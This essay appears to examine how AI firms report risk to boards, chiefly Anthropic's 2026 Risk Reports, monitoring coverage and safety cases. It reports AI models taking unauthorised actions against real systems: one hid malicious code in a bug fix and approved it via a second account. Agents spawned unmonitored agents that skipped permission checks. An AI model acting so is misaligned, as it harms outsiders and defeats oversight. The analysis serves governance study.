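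Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no right for the committee to approve or stop a release, and no rule on what the reports must contain or how often they must arrive. A control team could comply by sending "amber, stable" straight to the committee.

President Trump called the accord morally binding and thought that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. According to the two-page text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. By early December, no signatory seems to have announced a new board committee as a result.

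OpenAI already had a committee with some of these functions, so the accord may change little there. It could matter more at Google, Meta and xAI, which also signed, if they do more than rename an existing committee. Microsoft did not sign. The test of the accord will be whether an outside auditor at one of these companies can send directors a critical report that executives have not edited.

### Duties in Europe and California

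The European Union's AI Act already imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which commits it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signatories also agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, either to a board committee or to another suitable independent body. This oversight requirement is close to the accord's fourth layer. Because the AI Office receives the framework, it can ask why a company's overseer was given so little information.

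California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. The internal-use requirement matters because the Hugging Face incident began with models under test. The law leaves companies considerable freedom in how they arrange their governance, but it does require one kind of board report. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and must share these disclosures and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

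Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are similar, but the law also applies to its large competitors and concerns the disclosures themselves, so directors can hear about a danger that executives have missed or played down. The law would have helped OpenAI's directors in June 2026 only if an employee had been worried enough to use the channel and the next quarterly report had arrived before the attack.

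Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with the California and EU rules, which Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders.

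Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low bar because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI failed to meet that bar when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. If California's attorney general takes up the case, investigators could ask who approved that release and what the directors knew about it.

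## Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports and their one-word ratings

Anthropic's board and trustees receive each Risk Report, and the company publishes a redacted version. For each risk, the report gives a short verbal rating and detailed evidence, so outsiders can check how much of that evidence a director could learn from the rating alone.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) is about 100 pages long. The second (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July.

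| Risk | February rating | August rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

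The first row concerns models with wide access inside an AI company or a government. A misaligned model, roughly one that acts unethically or against its developers' intentions, could use that access to distort safety research, plant flaws in software or manipulate decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a short item based on another outlet's article, described this category as covering "smaller hazards". In February, Anthropic had called the category's potential impact nearly as big as that of the gravest threats it considers. A director who saw only the category's name and rating could easily make the same mistake.

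### "Very low" three times in a row

The misalignment rating has a longer history than the table shows. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for later reports, rated the risk from the previous summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report used almost the same words for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

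A dashboard that showed only the rating would have read "very low" until August, even though the company thought by April that the risk had risen. In August it would have changed to "low", making the increase look sudden.

The category also changed between February and August. In February it included models that do damage through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version leaves out honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The higher August rating therefore describes a narrower risk and is not quite comparable with the February one.

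### Eight claims and a multiplication

The August rating rests on a formula. Anthropic divides misalignment into what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is:

*chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

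Eight claims supply the inputs and set the limits of the argument. They are paraphrased here.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | In tests, models are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at hiding what they do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour so far seems to come from pursuing an assigned task too hard |
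| 3. Unknown, severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately misaligned a model, and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need many attempts, and monitors would catch at least one |
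| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Largely claim 1 |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Eight ways in which a catastrophe could begin |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to hide, and few people would want to do it |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic fills them in with words, so the result depends on how a reader interprets those words. For widespread unknown misalignment, one director might read "very unlikely" as a 1% chance that the misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" as a 70% chance that safeguards work. That gives a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and safeguards fail. A director who reads the same phrases as 8% and 55% gets 3.6%, twelve times as much.

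Most of the other claims depend on claim 1. If models could plan and act in secret, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of their intentions, and monitors would miss much of what mattered. Anthropic acknowledges that several claims would fail along with claim 1. Because the eight claims can fail together, they offer much less assurance than eight independent safeguards would.

The evidence for claim 1 also comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might be able to fool. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks claim 1 is probably true for now, but not because of the evidence offered.

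Anthropic also disclosed a training error that weakens the monitoring. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If developers reward or punish that reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or punished the reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. It believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

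### Whether the monitors would notice

Claim 5 is the easiest to check against events. Its argument is that a model would have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic would notice at least once. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that all the incidents behind the higher rating occurred in traffic where the company's monitor sampled only 0.2%.

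At that rate, if a model misbehaves in ten separate runs, the monitor has a 2% chance of sampling any of them. The chance reaches 50% at about 350 runs. Anthropic samples 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, which raises the chance for ten runs to 94%. Long runs improve these odds because they offer several chances to sample the misbehaviour, but the monitor must also recognise the problem. So the argument is good only where monitoring is heavy, but the same rating also covers use that is lightly monitored.

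Anthropic's own record partly supports this doubt. Mowshowitz notes that the company's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI.

In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents that skipped permission checks and ran unmonitored. Anthropic discovered these agents only when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

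### Why the rating moved

Anthropic said it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that the higher rating reflects greater uncertainty.

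Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the disclosures. On 30 July, the company reported the three break-ins, which it traced to a wrongly configured test environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

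The institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious one, it hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve the change. Anthropic published its report ten days after the institute's disclosure, before examining the transcripts.

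Raising a rating because of uncertainty can be logical. For example, an analyst might be confident that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. New incidents then convince the analyst that there is a 10% chance the argument for that figure is wrong, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year. The overall chance is now 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, which is six times as high, although the analyst still thinks 0.1% is probably right.

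A rating of "low" could mean either that the company has good evidence for a risk of 0.6%, or that it believes the risk is 0.1% but has a one in ten chance of being badly wrong. A board might respond to the first with stronger safeguards and to the second by commissioning a review of the company's argument. The novel weapons rating at least distinguishes the two cases, because it adds "with substantial uncertainty".

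The company's explanation also contradicts itself. The total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", as Anthropic states in claim 8, the total is at least "low" and the arguments could not have supported "very low". Mowshowitz makes this objection, and would lean towards "medium". Anthropic may have meant "low" in claim 8 more loosely, as "not high", but readers can't tell because the words have no fixed meanings.

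### Words without numbers

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says Risk Reports "quantify risk". But the safety policy it adopted in July attaches no probability to "low" or "very low", and Mowshowitz, who read all 186 pages, does not think the terms have a strict definition. A director at Anthropic could not look up whether Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of losing control over AI within a year would count as "low".

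The February report defines the size of the harm. For the misalignment category, Anthropic had in mind events that raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. The "very low" rating therefore describes the chance of an event that would make a catastrophe more likely, rather than the chance of the catastrophe itself. This is a reasonable way to think about sabotage, but few people would guess it from the rating alone.

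The August report also includes probabilities for novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to build such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. The overall estimates range from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

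The top of that range, one in 50 per decade, is 400 times the bottom and not obviously small. It equals about 0.2% a year, and Anthropic thinks such a weapon could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. The company estimates that even a 1% annual chance of another COVID-19 would mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A 0.2% annual chance of ten times the damage is twice as bad. The insurer's matrix would colour this risk green, because 0.2% a year falls in the lowest likelihood band.

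These figures describe the threat in general, not how much Claude adds to it, and Anthropic does not use them to define its rating. Mowshowitz considers several of them too low, a useful disagreement that was possible only because Anthropic had published them.

The rating for novel weapons stayed the same, but the threshold behind it changed. Until May, the policy's threshold covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold.

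Anthropic said it changed the test to track the threat more closely. Mowshowitz agrees that replacing experts is a sensible scenario to focus on, but worries about the others. The company loosened the test when its models were near or past the limit, and the JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank cases give a board good reason to ask about the timing. Directors who saw only the rating, "Low, with substantial uncertainty", would not know to ask.

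### A survey in place of saturated tests

Anthropic considers automated research dangerous because AI that does the work of human researchers could advance technology faster than governments can adapt, or let a misaligned model shape its successors. By February, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that evidence. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave it material that the public had not seen, including the survey questions. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

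An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box on the questionnaire as one who put it at 45%, so that difference was lost before anyone wrote a rating. METR rightly argued that such answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

Even so, five of the 16 did not choose that box at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The report stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also noted that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that one heading in the survey referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR found no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

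METR also objected that ruling out full automation of research does not rule out a dramatic speedup. AI could, for example, run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original evidence. A director who received only the rating would have been right about Opus 4.6, but with much less reason for confidence than "very low" suggests.

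Anthropic's response was limited, as far as METR's account shows. METR dropped two criticisms from its updated review because it expected the company to make clear that one respondent had not answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question, but its larger objections remained. METR also recommended an answer of "very unlikely", below 1%, as well as more participants and neutral wording.

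METR sent this review to Anthropic on 27 April, about two months after the report came out. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

The August report had better evidence. It gave results from a test built from problems that Anthropic's researchers had previously solved. The company's unreleased Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. If that estimate is right, a director can see from these figures roughly how far Anthropic's models are from that danger and that the gap is closing.

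Anthropic rated the risk "low" in August. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It is unclear whether the rating had risen since February, because that month's report gives "very low" in its table but calls the risk "low for the time being" in its text. The security blog's author counted the rating as unchanged.

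### Eleven months without filters

The February rating for known types of weapons was wrong because Anthropic did not know that some of its safeguards were off. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them.

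According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could stop even an unsophisticated attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of suspicious requests, so no report based on that log could have revealed the problem.

Anthropic then had another of its models search everything the contractors had sent. That model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get dangerous answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

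This is fairly reassuring, but the red-teaming conversations deserved a closer look. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Finding nothing bad in 30 of the 378 conversations is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 35 bad ones in the whole set, and reading the other 348 would not have taken very long.

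Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", explaining that the first report had not considered the contractor platforms. It also now considers it more likely that similar failures exist. The company had found and closed a gap in its defences, but a director who compared the two ratings might have thought that the models had become more dangerous.

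Anthropic also didn't know about one incident when it published its "very low" misalignment rating for Opus 4.6 in February. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in from a test environment, by an early version of that model in January. Staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

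The same article reports evidence against treating the break-ins as mere configuration accidents. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public library of Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When researchers altered the transcript to make it more obvious that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions.

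### The case for the reports

Anthropic chose to publish most of the facts that its critics now use. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but came round to them, calling the August one a moderately positive update overall because the company disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. The numbered claims also let critics dispute specific points, which a rating such as "amber, stable" does not. For example, a critic can reject claim 7 because a list of eight foreseen dangers gives little evidence about unforeseen ones, and Anthropic can answer that objection without defending the whole report.

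The direction of the change also counts in Anthropic's favour. Its executives published the higher risk rating even though they thought their arguments supported the lower one, whereas the two banks adjusted their measures and reported less risk.

However, candour about errors does not establish safety. Anthropic described the failures in the report as a representative sample, so readers do not know how many others there were. It also redacted some of what it included. The company had its own model, Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the review. The review called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely removed one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair,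 but a 24-minute review by the company's own model is weak evidence of quality.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's outside review of the same section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October, more than two months after the report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic again had the right to veto it, and again removed nothing.

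The security blog's author considered the ratings the least interesting part of the report and recommended the accounts of incidents instead. That advice seems right for directors too, since a detail like "the monitor sampled 0.2% of this traffic" gives them something to ask about, starting with what it would cost to sample more.

### What the directors had in front of them

Anthropic's directors should have received more than the public did, including the redacted incident and the internal feedback. That feedback may have been valuable because, according to the review by Mythos 5, the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published rating is a single word, and the public cannot see who disagreed or why.

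Nobody outside the company knows how the directors interpreted this material. At the reading speed Board Intelligence reports, 186 pages would take just over six hours, about as much time as an independent director spends on all board work in an average week. The executive summary, at about four pages, would take eight minutes. The directors may have read every page, or just read the summary and trusted the executives.

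The trustees gained the power in April to request an external review, but they had not requested one of the August report by the time it came out. They may have been satisfied with the report, or known that METR would review part of it anyway. The public documents show what Anthropic sent to its directors, but not what the directors read, asked or concluded. The minutes might show that, but outsiders would probably see them only if shareholders sued, as they did at Boeing.

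## Other reporting formats and the evidence for them

A company could give its directors a chart of possible losses, a measured limit or a written argument that the system is safe, instead of a one-word rating or a 186-page report. Each format has serious advocates, but hardly anyone has tested whether it helps directors make better decisions.

### Loss-exceedance curves

A loss-exceedance curve shows the chance that a year's losses will pass each amount. Suppose a company faces three independent risks:

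| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of bad refunds | 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| A leaked customer file | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
| An AI failure that harms many outsiders | 0.1% | $5 billion | $5 million |

The rarest risk accounts for two-thirds of the total expected loss of $7.5 million. The insurer's matrix would colour that risk green and the other two amber.

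Losses pass $50 million if either of the two larger events happens. The chance that neither does is 0.98 × 0.999, or 97.9%, so the chance of losing more than $50 million is about 2.1%. The same method gives an 11.9% chance of losing more than $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $1 billion. Plotting the chance of exceeding each amount produces a line that falls from left to right.

Real losses vary in size, so analysts usually estimate the curve by simulation. A computer simulates thousands of years, drawing each year's events and losses at random, and counts the years in which losses exceed each amount. The $5 billion event would occur only about ten times in 10,000 simulated years, so estimating the far end of the curve takes many more runs than estimating the rest.

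Directors can mark their risk appetite on the same chart. If they accept no more than a 1% chance of losing over $50 million, this company's 2.10% chance is about twice the limit. Cutting the chance of a leaked file from 2% to 0.9% would bring the company back under the limit and save $1.1 million a year on average. Halving the chance of the $5 billion loss would save $2.5 million a year on average, but would only lower the chance of losing over $50 million from 2.10% to 2.05%. A board with a single limit might therefore pay for the less valuable fix. It also needs a limit on the chance of a larger loss, perhaps one over $1 billion.

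Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with simulations and loss-exceedance curves, but reports no trial of them and belongs to a research group that is developing a tool for this kind of analysis. *Decision Making for Risk Management* (Edwards, Snyder and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence, from two experiments on ten types of chart. Participants saw eight scenarios with uncertain outcomes, answered questions about the charts, and chose whether to act. They read probabilities most accurately from complementary cumulative distributions, the statistical name for loss-exceedance curves. But they estimated averages best, and made the best choices about whether to act, when they used error bars and box plots. Time pressure made their choices worse, which is a concern for any format used in a board meeting with a full agenda.

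The charts that did best in those experiments could still leave out a rare catastrophe. In the example above, 88% of years have no loss, and an error bar covering the middle 90% of outcomes would run from zero to $5 million, which excludes both of the larger risks. A board that wants to see those risks needs the curve, even if it isn't the easiest chart to act on.

### How far experts disagree about the numbers

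The main objection to the curve is that it needs a probability for every loss, and for new AI harms those probabilities are guesses. The curve looks equally exact whichever guess is used, but the expected loss can change greatly. If the chance of the $5 billion loss were 1% instead of 0.1%, the company's expected loss would be $52.5 million a year. If it were 0.01%, the expected loss would be $3 million.

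Researchers have recently tried to improve on guesswork in estimating AI risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that many AI risks have no precedent, so early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement. The US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants, although it can draw on decades of operating experience.

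The most detailed attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. For one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI solved harder test tasks, then discussed their answers and estimated again.

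The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert apparently ignored the starting value the researchers had supplied and gave a figure a third its size. Collecting the estimates was also slow because each expert had to provide about 50 of them, twice.

For the other eight risk models, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware model, and the human experts expected AI to add far more risk than the simulated experts did, in places over ten times as much. In two of the nine models, expected losses came out lower with current AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which removed the largest losses and pulled down the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.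 They argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. A board could get the same benefit from a chart showing both the highest and lowest curves.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary even more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

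A director could easily misread that interval. It shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, but not how much the experts disagreed or whether they were right. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

They also cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. Both sets of estimates could fit on a single curve showing the chance of exceeding each death toll. In a table of one-word ratings, "high" from one group and "very low" from the other would look like a contradiction.

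Experts also tend to be too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian national security officials. Statements they thought were 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. The officials were answering survey questions and might take more care over a real decision. Two minutes of training made them significantly less overconfident, so a company could reasonably train its analysts before collecting their estimates. The bias was similar whether officials used numbers or words, so going back to verbal ratings would not remove it.

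*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information first. This contradicts the common worry that numbers encourage rash decisions by making guesses look scientific. The study is probably the closest evidence to a trial of board reports, because the experiments measured decisions and included experienced professionals. However, they tested numerical probabilities rather than curves, and the decisions concerned national security.

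In the same experiments, participants who had to estimate probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. This is a drawback for people who write reports, but its size is uncertain because the larger 2025 study found no such difference. Based on the two studies, a company has more reason to worry about how its analysts arrive at a number than about showing it to directors.

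### Limits that trigger an action

A board may not need a full estimate of the risk if it can agree in advance on what will happen when a measurement gets worse. Campos and colleagues pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. The risk tolerance and the level of the risk indicator together determine the minimum standard that the safeguard must meet. If the company can't meet that standard, development must stop until it can.

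For example, the insurer's board might accept no more than one expected successful attack a year on its email agent. The risk indicator is the number of hostile emails in the past three months, which the security team updates daily. The control indicator is the share of hostile test emails that succeed.

| Hostile emails in three months | Highest success rate allowed | Required action |
|---|---|---|
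| Up to 16 | 1.6% | The count goes in the board pack |
| 17 to 40 | 1.5% falling to 0.6% | A clerk approves every refund, and the security team tells the audit committee's chair within a day |
| More than 40 | Below 0.6% | The agent stops issuing refunds until the board agrees to restart it |

If the count reached 40, the insurer could expect 160 hostile emails a year, so no more than one in 160 could be allowed to succeed. To be 95% confident of meeting that standard, testers would need to send about 480 emails without any succeeding. Until they had done so, the clerk would approve every refund. The engineer who predicted a surge in attacks would no longer have to persuade the analyst, because they could check the prediction against the count.

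The measured success rate of 1.5% only just meets the limit in the first row, and the confidence interval runs up to 4.3%. Campos and colleagues want developers to use upper-bound estimates of what their models can do. A board that did the same here would use the 4.3% figure and would not launch the agent yet.

The limit can also cause false alarms. Even if hostile emails kept arriving at the expected rate of 48 a year, the count would exceed 16 by chance in about one of every ten quarters. The insurer could raise the limit to reduce false alarms, but would then be slower to notice a real increase.

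Some AI developers have written similar rules. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's framework, which required the company to restrict deployment if it could not achieve the necessary safeguards, and to pause further development if its security was inadequate. But the framework did not name an owner for each risk, so it's unclear who would be responsible for noticing the problem and invoking the rule.

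The strongest objection to limits is that staff can meet them by changing the measure, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it changed its assumption about depositors. At the insurer, the security team could lower the count by narrowing its definition of "hostile" or by installing a filter that deletes suspicious emails before anyone counts them. The board would see the same improvement in both cases, although only the filter might make the company safer. The team would find it harder to change the definition unnoticed if internal audit controlled it and reported any change to the directors.

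No published trial seems to compare boards that receive such indicators with boards that do not. The framework's use of methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power is a reason to take it seriously, but accident records give those industries a much better basis for setting limits than exists for AI. JPMorgan had many limits and still lost billions, so the action required when a limit is breached probably matters more than the limit itself.

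### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check against evidence. A reader can then see which claims the conclusion depends on.

Google DeepMind published such a case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming mainly that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company first argued that causing such harm would require both situational awareness, meaning the model's understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that the model did not have both.

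Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that the first part of the case was not well supported. Its counterexamples included a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change that involved no stealth.

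The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both events show that normal oversight can miss a single very harmful change, but since they were accidents, they don't show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose.

The reviewers found the test results moderately convincing evidence that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether Google had relied on the case to approve the model or had written it only as research. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision and deliberately looked for reasons to think the system unsafe. That may be too harsh for a research paper, but a director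 approving a release should want reviewers to do it.

Directors cannot repeat four person-months of work, but they could read a page with the main claim, the weakest step in the argument for it, and the reviewer's dissent in the reviewer's own words. METR (2026) stated its dissent on Anthropic's automated research rating in one sentence, accepting the rating but calling the evidence "inadequate to establish this". A director could reasonably conclude that the current model can stay in use, but that the company needs better evidence before releasing a stronger one.

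One objection to safety cases is that they are long and few directors can judge them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, said they had used a large amount of paper to call the Nimrod safe "when manifestly it was not". He complained that safety cases were bureaucratically long, obscurely worded and mostly left on a shelf. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", presumably so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety.

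One notorious failure does not show that safety cases usually fail. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a commentary published by the US Chemical Safety Board, objects that critics give the Nimrod case too much attention and neglect researchers who have found benefits. But Wilkinson accepts that there is no rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work. Such evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and the effect of a safety case is hard to separate from that of everything else a company does.

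AI may make the problem worse by making long documents easy to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody understands the system they describe. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the risks.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the person making a decision should also write a "personal understanding statement". It covers the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each, decision-makers must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and must list what they do not understand. The researchers wrote tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company but did not ask anyone to take them. Bloomfield also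 helped develop the safety case method that the proposal builds on, so this is not an independent assessment. A director might still benefit a good deal from the list of what is not understood, which takes one page and no special method.

### Direct access to experts

Each of these formats works better if directors can question the people who produced the report. But no published trial seems to test whether boards make better decisions when internal audit reports directly to the audit committee, when they have their own technical adviser, or when they meet privately with outside evaluators.

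The available evidence is about how access to a company helps reviewers. The team that examined Google DeepMind's case had little contact with the company beyond clarifying the main claim and inviting comments on a draft. It spent much of its time reconstructing risk scenarios and descriptions of the system that the company might already have had. With closer contact, the reviewers could have asked for the missing material early, or rejected the case until they received it.

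When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and a draft of the company's internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR could therefore judge whether Anthropic had removed anything important from the public version, which an outsider reading only that version could not do.

The comparison does not prove that access made the difference, because different teams reviewed different documents. A reviewer could also become too close to a company that can withdraw its cooperation. But access on this scale is at least practical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR would benefit from more demand for such work,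 but the participation of these four competitors is a matter of record.

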